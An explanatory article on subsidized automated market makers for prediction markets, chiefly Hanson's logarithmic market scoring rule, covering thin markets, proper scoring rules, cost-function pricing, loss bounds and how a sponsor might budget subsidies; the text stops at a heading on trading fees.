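# Subsidized market makers for forecasting many questions with few traders

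## Why markets with few traders need a market maker

A prediction market is a market in shares that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Its purpose is to combine scattered opinions into a single forecast, and such forecasts have a respectable record. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) cites one comparison in which the Iowa Electronic Market, which trades on American presidential elections, came closer than opinion polls 451 times out of 596, and another in which small markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official printer sales forecasts six times out of eight. But these markets need people who will trade with one another, and an organisation that wants forecasts on hundreds of questions from a handful of staff has too few of them. A subsidized market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell at prices that follow a fixed rule, lets staff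 trade without waiting for one another. Its sponsor accepts a limited loss in return for the information the trades reveal.

### A share in an event

A share might pay $1 if a new harbour bridge opens to traffic by 30 June, and nothing otherwise. The share is worth 60 cents to someone who puts the chance at 60%, because that is what it would return on average. If it trades at 40 cents, she expects to gain 20 cents by buying. Someone who puts the chance at 30% expects to gain 10 cents by selling at the same price, and he can sell a share he does not own if he deposits enough to cover the payout. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it. When the price settles at 40 cents, nobody with money left to bet thinks it is worth trading to move it, and one can read the price as a 40% chance that the bridge will open by the deadline.

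A market price only approximates a probability, because it balances the money on two sides rather than averaging traders' opinions. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) recounts the economist Charles Manski's result that a price does not determine the average belief when traders differ in their beliefs or their appetite for risk. The accuracy of prices also depends on timing. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) examined 23 million trades on sports contracts at the American exchange Kalshi and found that prices matched the frequency of events almost perfectly in the middle of a contract's life but departed from it sharply as expiry approached.

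### Why the order book stands empty

Many exchanges run on an order book, which economists also call a continuous double auction. Traders post offers and wait for others to accept them. The highest price that anyone offers to pay is the bid, the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell is the ask, and the gap between the two is the spread. With plenty of traders the spread is narrow. On 30 January 2012 the offers on the online exchange Intrade put Barack Obama's chance of re-election between 53.3% and 53.9%. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (Fortnow and Sami, 2018) reports that the spread on whether Sarah Palin would endorse Mitt Romney ran from 15.1 to 99.0. The midpoint, 57, is meaningless as a forecast, because a trader with any belief between 15.1% and 99.0% would have found no offer worth accepting.

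The Palin question was a thin market, one with so few traders that a willing counterparty is often missing. Suppose the harbour bridge question is one of 200 that a charity has put to its five analysts, and each analyst knows something about 20 of them, scattered at random. On average, about 118 questions will have no informed analyst, about 66 will have exactly one, and only about 16 will have two or more. An order book might work for those 16, but it can't work for the 66 with one informed analyst. Her colleagues know that they know nothing about the question, so they have no reason to accept her offer, and her information never reaches the market price.

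Even on the sixteen, two analysts must turn up at the same moment, or one of them must leave an offer standing, which is a poor bet. Say an analyst thinks the bridge has a 40% chance and offers a share at 45 cents. If a colleague with no special knowledge buys it, the analyst gains 5 cents on average. But if the contractor announces that work is ahead of schedule, and the chance jumps to 80%, the first colleague to read the news buys at 45 cents and the analyst is 35 cents worse off. If the news had been bad, nobody would have bought. Hanson says in *Issues In Information Market Design* that people don't bother to post offers unless they expect a quick acceptance, because public news can hurt the person who is waiting but cannot help her.

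Traders say the quicker buyer has "picked off" the stale offer. In the example, one such loss cancels the gain from seven ordinary sales, and a question that gets one trade a month will not get that many before the next piece of news. A colleague who has privately telephoned the contractor is as dangerous as a public announcement. The analyst can protect herself by asking for 99 cents, which is one way spreads like Intrade's arise, or by posting nothing.

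Traders also have a theoretical reason to stay away. One trader's winnings are another's losses, so a colleague's eagerness to buy at 45 cents is evidence that the share is worth more. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey concluded from this reasoning in 1982 that rational people who have already hedged their risks and care only about money should not bet against each other, even when each knows things the others do not. People do bet a great deal in real markets, which Hanson attributes to widespread irrationality or a wish to show off expertise. Elections and football matches attract plenty of both, but two hundred questions about bridges probably would not.

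Even large exchanges have markets with few traders, because traders concentrate on a few questions. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari, 2026) analysed 1.14 billion transactions on Polymarket, one of the largest exchanges, where more than three million accounts had traded on about 764,000 events. One per cent of the events accounted for 64% of the volume. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) covers 600 Polymarket markets. In the median market, the posted offers that were accepted came from the equivalent of 32 equally active accounts, but one to three accounts dominated some thin or niche markets.

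Markets on unlikely events fare worst because sellers must make a large deposit. Someone who sells a share at 5 cents locks up the other 95 cents until resolution, the official decision on what happened. *A Portfolio Underwriting AMM for Tail Liquidity in Rare-Event Prediction Markets* (Li, Chaliasos and Xu, 2026) examines active Polymarket questions with one side priced below 5 cents. On 93% of them, a buyer could not get 100,000 shares of that side for less than twice the price midway between bid and ask. At the midway price, those shares would cost less than $5,000.

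Exchanges have tried to bring scarce traders together. A call market gathers all trades at fixed times so that no offer waits for long, and matching software can search for combinations of three or more offers that fit together when no two of them match. These methods need at least two interested people per question, so they don't help with the sixty-six questions that have only one informed analyst each.

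### Paying one forecaster at a time

An older method gets an honest forecast out of a single person with no counterparty at all. A proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which a forecaster expects most by reporting their true probability. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published one in 1950, based on squared errors, and the statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule in 1952. Under Good's rule the forecaster receives

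score = *a* + *b* log(*r*)

where *r* is the probability that she had given to whatever actually happened, *a* is a fixed payment and *b* sets the size of the stakes. Let *b* be $10, take natural logarithms, and set *a* at $6.93, so that a report of 50% earns nothing either way. An analyst who really believes that the bridge has a 70% chance then faces these choices:

| Her report | Payment if the bridge opens | Payment if it does not | What she expects on average |
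|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| 60% | $1.82 | −$2.23 | $0.61 |
| 70% | $3.36 | −$5.11 | $0.82 |
| 80% | $4.70 | −$9.16 | $0.54 |
| 90% | $5.88 | −$16.09 | −$0.71 |

Under this scoring rule, a forecaster earns the most on average by reporting the probability she believes. Exaggerating her confidence would slightly raise her reward for being right but greatly raise her penalty for being wrong, and that penalty grows without limit as her report approaches certainty. This argument assumes that she cares only about her average winnings. A known fix for people who dislike risk is to pay them in lottery tickets. Weather forecasters, economists and examiners have all used scoring rules.

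The scoring rule doesn't combine several people's forecasts. If the charity pays all five analysts by the rule, it gets five separate forecasts and may have to make five payments. Suppose two of the analysts start from 50% and both report 70%. If they read the same newspaper article, the right combined forecast is still 70%. If each found an independent piece of evidence, together they justify about 84%. The reports are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only the reports can be right in both.

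Christian Genest and James Zidek reviewed the mathematics of combining opinions in 1986, and Hanson draws a discouraging result from their survey. Ideally, a combining formula would keep two events independent when every forecaster thinks they are independent. It would also give the same answer whether new evidence arrives before or after the combining, and whether an irrelevant variable is dropped before or after. Any formula that satisfies two of these three conditions must copy one forecaster and ignore the rest. An imperfect average may still forecast well, and experiments can test whether it does. But when Hanson wrote, the usual practice was to give up on combining opinions and appoint a single expert for each variable.

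A betting market avoids the difficulty of combining separate forecasts because its traders see the current price and react to it. An analyst who finds the price at 70% and knows that it already reflects yesterday's newspaper can adjust it using her own evidence. Betting markets therefore work better than scoring rules for groups, but worse for one person.

### One scoring rule, shared

Hanson proposed letting everyone use the same scoring rule in turn, which he called a market scoring rule. The market always displays one current forecast. Anyone may replace it at any time if they agree to pay the previous person according to the old forecast, and they are then paid according to the new one. The version built from the logarithmic score, the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), has convenient formulas for prices and costs.

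The sponsor opens the bridge question at 50%, and the first analyst moves the forecast to 70%. According to the table above, she stands to gain $3.36 if the bridge opens and lose $5.11 if it does not. Her possible gain and loss are the same as if she had spent $5.11 on 8.47 shares at an average price of about 60 cents, which is between the old forecast and the new. Raising the forecast therefore amounts to buying shares, and lowering it to selling them. A second analyst then moves the forecast from 70% to 80%. His payoff is the difference between the table's rows for those two forecasts, so he gains $1.34 if the bridge opens and loses $4.05 if it does not.

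Neither analyst needed the other to take part. If the second had never appeared, the first would have faced an ordinary scoring rule, with the same expected profit of 82 cents and the same reason to be honest. The market maker can therefore handle the sixty-six questions on which one person knows something. The sponsor's money also removes Milgrom and Stokey's objection, because traders no longer profit only from each other's losses. When many people take part, the rule works as a market in which each trader responds to the previous trader's forecast. An analyst with little to stake may move the forecast only part of the way to her belief, but on a yes-or-no question she still moves it directly towards that belief, as Fortnow and Sami note.

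The payments between successive users cancel, so the sponsor owes only the difference in score between the last forecast and the first. In the example, the sponsor pays $4.70 if the bridge opens and collects $9.16 if it does not. The sponsor loses the most, $6.93, when the final forecast is certain and correct. This limit is the same for five analysts or five hundred. Over two hundred such questions, the charity risks at most $1,386, while paying five people separately could cost five times as much.

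Some of these ideas date back to 1971. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, credits the statistician Leonard Savage with observing that year that answering a scoring rule about one quantity is the same as choosing how much to buy from a continuous schedule of offers. The economist Fischer Black wrote about automating a stock exchange in the same year. By the time Hanson published, the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a website for speculating on films and their stars, was running automated market makers on thousands of titles. In a commentary for The Journal of Prediction Markets' *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets* (2009), Hanson credits Savage and Black with the basic result, a market maker that can trade forever with a bounded loss. He writes that his original contribution, if he made one, was to extend such programs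 to bets on combinations of events.

### What the sponsor pays for

According to the same commentary, the main job of any market maker is to connect people who want to trade at different times, for example by buying from one on Monday and selling to another on Thursday. Very active markets hardly need this service. Where trades are large but sporadic, a skilled human can make a living from it by judging which traders know something and which do not. Small markets cannot afford such a person, and a program that tried to imitate one would risk losing money to cleverer traders, who might even find a cycle of trades that drained its cash each time they repeated it.

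Savage's and Black's kind of program is safe because it does much less. It sets its price only from its inventory, the stock of shares it has bought and sold so far, so a trader who makes a series of trades that returns the inventory to its starting point neither gains nor loses money. Hanson concedes that such a program will rarely do the job optimally, but it will always quote a price, so there will be some trading where there might otherwise be none.

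A subsidized market maker also loses money to people who know more than it does, which an ordinary dealer tries hard to avoid. For a sponsor who wants forecasts, those losses are the payment for them. The sponsor could instead attract informed traders by paying other people to trade at random, which would give the informed traders someone to profit from, but random trades would also make the price noisier. Hanson argues that a subsidized market maker attracts the same informed traders without the noise, and that its money goes on average to those who bring new information.

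The rule pays traders for moving the forecast with information that is new to the market, regardless of how much work it took to find. An analyst who copies the contractor's announcement into the forecast a minute before her colleagues do earns as much as one who worked out the opening date a month earlier and moved the forecast by the same amount.

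## How the logarithmic market scoring rule sets prices

Changing an LMSR forecast and trading shares are two ways of describing the same action. The trader's profit must be the same under both descriptions whatever the outcome, which determines how much the market maker charges for the shares.

### From scores to shares

Take a question with several possible outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. The market gives outcome *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, and a trader changes it to *p*′ᵢ. If outcome *i* occurs, she receives her own forecast's score and pays the old one's, so the fixed payment *a* in Good's rule cancels. Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, write what remains as

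profit if *i* occurs = *b* ln(*p*′ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and *b* is the liquidity parameter, which sets how much money it takes to move the price. For a given *b*, a trader's profit depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a trader who doubles the probability of the true outcome earns the same amount whether she raises it from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%.

Now let the market maker sell a share in each outcome, which pays $1 if that outcome occurs. Write *q*ᵢ for the number of shares in outcome *i* that traders hold, and **q** for the whole list of these numbers. The cost function *C*(**q**) gives the total money collected when those shares are outstanding, so a trader who changes the list from **q** to **q**′ pays *C*(**q**′) − *C*(**q**). If outcome *i* occurs, her profit is the number of shares in *i* that she bought, less what she paid. Chen and Pennock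 (2007), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, make this equal to the profit from the scoring rule by requiring, for every outcome,

*b* ln(*p*ᵢ) = *q*ᵢ − *C*(**q**)

Dividing by *b* and taking exponentials turns this into *p*ᵢ = exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) / exp(*C*/*b*), where exp(*x*) means e to the power *x*. The probabilities must add up to 1, so exp(*C*/*b*) must equal the sum of all the exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) terms. That gives the two formulas of the LMSR:

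*C*(**q**) = *b* ln(exp(*q*₁/*b*) + exp(*q*₂/*b*) + …)

*p*ᵢ = exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) / (exp(*q*₁/*b*) + exp(*q*₂/*b*) + …)

The second formula is the slope of the first, so the forecast *p*ᵢ is also the price per share that the market maker charges for a very small purchase of outcome *i*.

Before anyone has traded, the cost formula gives *C* = *b* ln 2 for a yes-or-no question. Traders pay only differences in *C*, so this nonzero starting value doesn't affect what they pay. One can read it as the sponsor's deposit, and it equals the most the sponsor can lose.

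### A trade from 50% to 80%

Suppose the charity opens its harbour bridge question with *b* at $100 and both prices at 50 cents. An analyst who believes YES has an 80% chance buys YES shares until their price reaches 80 cents. This raises the ratio of the YES price to the NO price from 1 to 4. The price formula gives this ratio as exp(*q*₁/*b*) / exp(*q*₂/*b*), where *q*₁ counts YES shares and *q*₂ counts NO shares, so she buys 100 × ln 4 = 138.6 shares. The cost function rises from 100 × ln(1 + 1), which is $69.31, to 100 × ln(4 + 1), which is $160.94. She pays the difference, $91.63.

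If the bridge opens on time, her shares pay $138.63 and she gains $47.00. If it doesn't, she loses the $91.63 she paid. The scoring rule gives the same figures without using the number of shares, since 100 × ln(0.8/0.5) is 47.00 and 100 × ln(0.2/0.5) is −91.63.

Her average price is 66 cents, because each share costs slightly more than the one before. Splitting the purchase into stages, and carrying on past 80%, shows how the charge builds up:

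| Move in the YES price | Shares bought | Cost | Average price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 40.55 | $22.31 | 55.0 cents |
| 60% to 70% | 44.18 | $28.77 | 65.1 cents |
| 70% to 80% | 53.90 | $40.55 | 75.2 cents |
| 80% to 90% | 81.09 | $69.31 | 85.5 cents |
| 90% to 99% | 239.79 | $230.26 | 96.0 cents |

*Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) states that, for any starting price, the number of shares needed to move the price from *p* to *p*′ is *b* times the change in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Those shares cost *b* times the logarithm of (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*′). Halving the gap between the price and 100% costs $69.31 whether the price moves from 80% to 90% or from 90% to 95%, and no finite sum takes it to 100%. The possible profit shrinks as the price rises, and the shares bought between 80% and 90% can earn only $11.78.

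Traders usually have a sum to spend rather than a target price. Henry Berg and Todd Proebsting, who ran LMSR markets at Microsoft, published the formulas for such cases in The Journal of Prediction Markets. Spending *K* dollars on YES shares at price *p* moves the price to 1 − (1 − *p*) exp(−*K*/*b*). If the bridge question is at 50%, a colleague can spend $50 to move it to 69.7% and receive 83.2 shares. The same formulas work from any opening price. A sponsor who wants to open at 30% can start the count of YES shares at −84.7, as though traders had already sold that many.

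### What the trader expects to earn

The analyst stops buying when the price reaches 80 cents because any further share would cost more than she expects it to pay. She thinks she has an 80% chance of gaining $47.00 and a 20% chance of losing $91.63, so her expected profit is $19.27.

That figure has a general form. If her beliefs are *r*ᵢ and she moves every price to match them, she expects

*b* × (*r*₁ ln(*r*₁/*p*₁) + *r*₂ ln(*r*₂/*p*₂) + …)

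The sum in brackets, here 0.193, is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between her beliefs and the old prices. It is the standard measure in information theory of how much one probability distribution adds to another. A trader therefore expects a profit proportional to the information she believes she is adding, and expects no profit if she agrees with the current prices. *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues, 2014) derives this result for a wider class of markets that includes the LMSR.

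Expected profit grows much faster than the size of the correction. An analyst who moves the bridge forecast from 50% to the probability she believes has an expected profit of 50 cents if she moves it to 55%, $2.01 if she moves it to 60%, and nearly ten times that if she moves it to 80%. An analyst with a small adjustment to make may reasonably decide that it isn't worth logging in.

Traders who arrive in turn share the reward according to how much each improves the forecast. Suppose one analyst moves the price on the bridge question from 50% to 70%, a second moves it to 80%, and 80% is the right probability given everything the two know. At that probability, the first can expect to earn $16.70 and the second $2.57, which add up to the same $19.27. The second can expect less because the first had already corrected most of the error in the price.

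This assumes a trader who cares only about her average winnings, has enough money and learns nothing from the price itself. Abernethy and colleagues also model a trader who dislikes risk, with a caution that does not depend on her wealth. She moves the log-odds only a fixed fraction of the way to her belief. With one plausible degree of caution, she would go half the way and leave the bridge at 66.7%, risking $40.55 instead of $91.63.

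### Why a round trip earns nothing

If the analyst buys her 138.6 shares and sells them back before anyone else trades, she receives exactly the $91.63 that she paid. The result is the same if she sells in fifty lots or buys and resells NO shares along the way, because the cost depends only on the value of *C* at the start and at the end. This property, called path independence, rules out the cash-draining cycles of trades that Hanson warned of. If a colleague pushes the price up before she sells, she receives more than she paid, but the market maker's total takings still depend only on how many shares are outstanding at the end.

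Path independence requires the program to give the same quote whenever traders hold the same shares, which is difficult when a market has very many outcomes. Yahoo's Predictalot, a play-money market on the American college basketball tournament, estimated its LMSR prices by random sampling because exact calculation was impractical. *Efficient Market Making via Convex Optimization, and a Connection to Online Learning* (Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan, 2013) points out that two requests for a quote could therefore return different prices with no trade in between, and traders could profit from the difference.

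Traders can also make a certain profit from a market maker whose prices don't sum to $1. Exactly one outcome will pay $1 per share, so if the prices added up to 95 cents, a trader could profit by buying one share in every outcome, and if they added up to $1.05, by selling one share in each. Chen and Vaughan prove that prices always sum to 1 if and only if buying *k* shares of every outcome always costs *k* dollars. The LMSR meets this condition because adding *k* to every *q*ᵢ multiplies each exponential by exp(*k*/*b*), and the logarithm, multiplied by *b*, turns that common factor into an extra cost of *k* dollars.

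Selling YES shares is therefore the same bet as buying NO shares. Our analyst could likewise have sold 138.6 NO shares instead of buying YES. She would have received $47.00 at once and owed $138.63 if the bridge failed to open, leaving her $47.00 up or $91.63 down, as before. Berg and Proebsting recommend letting people bet against an outcome by buying equal numbers of shares in all the others, because someone who sells shares she does not own takes on a debt that the organisers must track and perhaps collect.

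### Rounding errors

These guarantees assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. If a market accepts orders for thousandths of a share but rounds money to the nearest cent, 0.009 of a share at a price of 50 cents would cost 0.45 cents, which rounds to zero. A script that placed this order a thousand times would get nine shares for free.

Berg and Proebsting prevent this by rounding every step against the trader. The program first calculates the number of shares, rounding down when a trader buys and up when she sells. It then calculates the money for that number of shares, rounding up what she pays and rounding down what she receives. In their worked example, a question about annual sales has four possible answers, a share in the correct answer pays $100 in play money, and *b* is about 463. A trader spends $5,000 on 174.004846 shares of one answer, which raises its price from $25.00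 to $32.67. When she sells them all back, she receives $4,999.999916, a loss of less than a hundredth of a cent. They report that traders at Microsoft never noticed such losses.

They also advise keeping the number of outstanding shares as the permanent record and calculating prices from it each time. A program can store a share count exactly but most prices only approximately, and the rounding errors accumulate over thousands of trades.

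If the market sells only whole shares, there is a gap between what a trader pays for a share and what she gets for selling one. With *b* at $100 and the price at 50%, buying one share costs 50.125 cents and selling one brings in 49.875 cents. A trader whose belief lies between those figures has no reason to trade. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2011), in *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making*, treat this gap as a loss of information, since the sponsor learns only that her belief lies inside it. The gap is trivial here, but with *b* at $10 it would be ten times as wide.

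### The family of cost functions

The LMSR is one of many market makers that avoid these problems. Chen and Pennock derive a large group of them by asking how a cautious gambler would quote prices. The gambler has a fixed opinion about the outcomes and a utility function, which measures how much each level of wealth is worth to him. He accepts any trade that leaves his expected utility unchanged, without trying to increase it.

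Hanson's LMSR sets the same prices as a market maker whose utility is −exp(−*wealth*/*b*) and who initially thinks all outcomes are equally likely. On the bridge question, he starts with the $69.31 deposit. After the analyst's purchase he has $160.94 in cash and owes $138.63 if the bridge opens, so he will end with $22.31 if it opens and $160.94 if it doesn't. An extra dollar is now worth four times as much to him if the bridge opens as if it doesn't, so he quotes 80 cents for opening and 20 cents for not opening. He still thinks the chance of opening is 50%, and the price has moved only because he would lose money if the bridge opened.

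*Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) states the same condition in terms of the market maker's holdings. If *x* and *y* are the numbers of YES and NO shares it holds, counting each dollar of cash as one share of each, then exp(−*x*/*b*) + exp(−*y*/*b*) must always equal 1. When *b* = 100, *x* = 22.31 and *y* = 160.94, the two terms are 0.8 and 0.2, which are the YES and NO prices.

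A different utility function for the gambler gives a different market maker. A gambler with no aversion to risk would keep selling YES shares at 50 cents without limit and could lose any amount, so Chen and Pennock exclude this case.

Abernethy and colleagues start instead from what a sponsor should want. Their first condition is path independence, and it already implies a cost function. Let *C*(**q**) be the charge for buying the bundle **q** from the opening position. Someone who buys **q** and then a further bundle **r** must pay as much as someone who buys both at once, so the second purchase has to cost *C*(**q** + **r**) − *C*(**q**). They add four more conditions:

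- a definite price exists at every moment;
- buying a bundle never makes it cheaper;
- no trade guarantees a profit;
- traders can bring the prices as close as they like to any consistent set of beliefs.

Together these force the cost function to be convex, meaning that its slope never falls as traders buy more of the same bundle. They also show that every suitable cost function has the form

*C*(**q**) = the largest value, over all forecasts **x**, of (*x*₁*q*₁ + *x*₂*q*₂ + …) − *R*(**x**)

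and that the forecast which achieves the largest value is the list of current prices. (The statement is for markets with one share per outcome. Their result also covers shares with more complicated payoffs.) The designer's only freedom is the choice of *R*, a strictly convex function that acts as a brake. Without it, the formula would put all the probability on whichever outcome had the most shares.

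For the LMSR, *R* is *b* times the sum of *x*ᵢ ln(*x*ᵢ). That sum is the negative of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. When traders hold 138.6 YES shares, the expression equals 158.1 at a forecast of 70%, 160.9 at 80% and 157.3 at 90%. The market maker chooses 80% because it gives the highest value, which is the $160.94 from the cost function.

Entropy is a convenient choice of *R* because its slope becomes infinitely steep near 0% and 100%, which keeps prices from reaching either extreme, while its value stays finite, which limits the sponsor's loss. A quadratic *R*, which corresponds to Brier's scoring rule, lacks the steep slope. If the sponsor of the bridge question risked the same $69.31 on a quadratic market maker, each YES share would raise the price by a constant 0.18 cents, and the price would reach exactly $1 after 277 shares. Abernethy and colleagues note that the price can then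 stay there, with the market maker charging a full dollar for a share that can never pay more.

Machine learning researchers had meanwhile been using the LMSR's price formula in an algorithm called Randomized Weighted Majority, which gives each of several advisers a weight that shrinks exponentially with the adviser's past errors. Chen and Vaughan show that if one treats outcomes as advisers and share purchases as negative errors, the weights become LMSR prices. The limit on the sponsor's loss becomes a limit on how much worse the algorithm can do than its best adviser. Chen and Vaughan take this as a clue to why such markets forecast well. However, the guarantee holds for any sequence of trades, including foolish ones, so it cannot by itself explain accuracy.

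### What only the logarithmic rule leaves alone

The LMSR is the only market scoring rule under which, on a question with three or more outcomes, selling one outcome to fund the purchase of another leaves the prices of the rest unchanged. Suppose the bridge question offers "by 30 June", "later this year" and "next year or never", each priced at one third, with *b* at $100. An analyst learns that the contractor's site lease ends in June. This makes her favour the first answer over the second, but she knows nothing about the chance that the work slips into next year. She sells 69.3 shares of "later this year" and uses the proceeds to buy 40.5 shares of "by 30 June". The prices become 50% for "by 30 June" and 16.7% for "later this year", while "next year or never" stays at 33.3%.

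The price of "next year or never" could not have moved, because the trader gains and loses nothing if that outcome occurs. Under the logarithmic rule, her profit in that case is *b* times the logarithm of the new price over the old, which is zero only if the price is unchanged. This holds because the logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The quadratic score depends on all three probabilities. Under that rule, a trade that raised "by 30 June" to 50% while risking nothing on "next year or never" would have raised the latter to 36.8% without any evidence for the change.

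Hanson proves that with three or more outcomes the logarithmic rule is the only one that always behaves this way. He values the property because it lets people correct the part of a forecast they understand without disturbing the parts that others have set. It is also why a bet on one event given another does not change the probability of the given event. The property makes no difference on a single yes-or-no question, because a change in one price must change the other under any rule. A sponsor with two hundred separate yes-or-no questions therefore gains nothing from it until the questions are linked.

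## What the subsidy can cost and what it buys

The liquidity parameter *b* also sets how much the sponsor of an LMSR can lose. When outcome *i* occurs, the market maker pays $1 for every share of *i* that traders have bought since the opening, and it keeps the money it has collected. Its loss is the difference. The pricing condition *b* ln(*p*ᵢ) = *q*ᵢ − *C*(**q**) holds at the opening and at the close, and subtracting one from the other gives

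loss if *i* occurs = *b* ln(closing price of *i* / opening price of *i*)

No price can exceed $1, so the market maker loses at most *b* ln(1/*p*) when an outcome that opened at price *p* occurs. If all *n* outcomes open at the same price, 1/*n*, the maximum loss is *b* ln *n*. With *b* at $20, that is $13.86 for a yes-or-no question and $41.59 for a question with eight possible answers.

A sponsor who opens a question at unequal prices takes a larger risk on the unlikely outcome. If she opens a yes-or-no question at 5%, she can lose $59.91 if the event happens and $1.03 if it doesn't. Hanson shows that her expected loss is smallest when she opens at her own beliefs. If 5% is right, she expects to pay at most $3.97, even if traders eventually learn the answer for certain. If she opened at 50% instead, the first analyst to correct the price to 5% would expect to earn $9.89 without telling her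 anything new. Berg and Proebsting find equal opening prices simpler in practice and note that this profit may help by encouraging people to trade early. They also suggest auctioning the right to trade first.

A different formula could lower the limit on losses, but only by providing less liquidity at some prices. Chen and Pennock prove that if two market makers treat all outcomes alike and have the same worst-case loss, neither can be more liquid than the other at every price. They also find which market maker guarantees a given minimum liquidity with the smallest worst-case loss. An LMSR with *b* at $20 needs a purchase of about 0.8 shares to move the price from 50% to 51%, and more shares per point everywhere else. A market maker that required 0.8 shares per point at every price would risk $10 instead of $13.86. With the extra $3.86 of risk, the LMSR's price moves less per share near 0%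 and 100%.

### Actual and expected losses

The sponsor loses the maximum amount only if the market closes with the correct answer at 100%. Suppose the market on the harbour bridge question starts at 50%, with *b* at $100, and closes at 90%. The sponsor loses $58.78 if the bridge opens on time and gains $160.94 if it does not. If 90% is the right probability, her expected loss is $36.81.

According to Hanson, a sponsor who accepts the closing forecast generally expects to pay *b* times the fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, from the market's opening to its close. If nobody moves the price, the sponsor pays nothing.

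Now let the charity put 500 yes-or-no questions to its staff, each opening at 50% with *b* at $20. Its worst-case loss is $6,931. If every market closes at 80% or 20%, the charity loses $9.40 on each question where the favoured answer is right and gains $18.33 where it is wrong. The total then depends on how often the favourites win:

| How the 500 markets close | Average result for the charity |
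|---|---|
| Nobody trades | $0 |
| At 80% or 20%, and favourites win 65% of the time | gain of $152 |
| At 80% or 20%, and favourites win 80% of the time | loss of $1,927 |
| At 80% or 20%, and favourites win 90% of the time | loss of $3,314 |
| At certainty, and always right | loss of $6,931 |

The third row is the one to budget for because its prices are calibrated, meaning events priced at 80% happen 80% of the time. If the questions are independent, chance will rarely move the total by more than $500 either way. A steel shortage that delayed every building project at once could move it much further, but the total can never exceed $6,931. Hanson shows that also letting people bet on combinations of the questions need not raise the expected cost.

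A profit for the sponsor usually means the forecasts were inaccurate. The market maker in the second row makes money because its traders were overconfident, and Abernethy and colleagues likewise attribute its possible profit to final prices far from the truth. A sponsor who judged the programme by its profit would therefore usually reward inaccurate forecasts.

### Dividing a fixed budget

*lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes *b* as the price a sponsor offers for information. With *b* at $20, a trader earns $13.86 for supplying one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. An analyst who correctly moves a forecast from 50% to 80% supplies about 0.28 of a bit and expects to earn $3.85.

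That might be enough for a colleague who already knows something and needs a minute to enter it, but not for one who would have to spend an afternoon making telephone calls. If the research takes $30 worth of somebody's time, *b* must be at least $156 for the same correction to be worth making. The worst case on each question is then a loss of $108, and the charity's $6,931 covers 64 questions instead of 500. The charity can therefore pay for research if it concentrates the money on fewer questions instead of spreading it evenly to collect what its staff already know.

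The post recommends a higher *b* for more important questions, and one can estimate a question's importance in dollars by working out what a forecast would change. Suppose the charity can hire a ferry for July for $4,000, and will lose $10,000 if it has no ferry and the bridge is late. If the forecast gives the bridge a 50% chance of opening on time, the charity hires the ferry, since going without would cost $5,000 on average. It would still hire the ferry if research moved the forecast to 20%, but at 80% it would cancel and cut its expected cost from $4,000 to $2,000. If the two results are equally likely, the research is worth $1,000 on average, far more than the $30 it costs.

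The sponsor pays little for a question on which no one learns anything, so the chance that anyone can find the answer matters less than it may seem. But she still has to hold the worst-case loss in reserve. If there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody can find out when the bridge will open, reserving $108 buys an expected benefit of $100. The same reserve would bring a larger expected benefit on a question that somebody can probably answer and whose answer is worth $300.

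The charity can also divide the money over time. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) suggests that a market on a release date could spread its support over the contract's life according to when evidence arrives. In the paper's simulations, ideal liquidity raised the score for a market's overall performance by 0.37 when it was the first improvement and by nothing when it was the last, while better information raised the score by 0.09 when it came first and by 0.33 when it came last. In that model, a sponsor should first make trading possible and then spend on better information. The LMSR's loss limit caps only the total and doesn't determine at which prices and times the money is spent. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* addresses that question.

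### Subsidies in points

A sponsor that runs a market on play money can cover any loss, because it issues the points itself. It spends real money only on the prizes it gives for points. If the prizes total $1,000, it spends $1,000 whether the market maker loses 1,927 points or ten times as many. Raising *b* on every question therefore no longer increases the total reward for information. Instead, it shifts prize money from people who keep their opening balance without trading to people who trade well. The sponsor can still steer traders towards important questions by setting a higher *b* on those than on others.

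The way points are converted into prizes can remove the incentive to trade honestly. If only the top few traders win anything, someone in tenth place gains nothing from a small, sound profit and may as well stake everything on a long shot. Berg and Proebsting warn that even a published ranking has some of this effect on competitive people. Their remedy is to turn points into raffle tickets, so that each point adds equally to the chance of a prize. Traders at Microsoft were frustrated when someone with a small balance won, so the organisers sometimes awarded a large prize by lottery and a smaller one to the top trader.

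Real money avoids the conversion problem, but the sponsor must have enough cash to cover the worst-case loss, and traders must put up their own money. A trader who will not see her money for years also gives up interest. Suppose she is sure that an event two years away will not happen, and a share that pays $1 if it doesn't costs 97 cents. She would earn about 1.5% a year, less than she might get from a savings account, so she doesn't buy, and the price doesn't reflect her view. Exchanges can pay traders interest while they wait. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Polymarket was paying 3.25% a year on eligible positions in certain long-dated markets, such as the one on the 2028 presidential election.

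### What trading fees do

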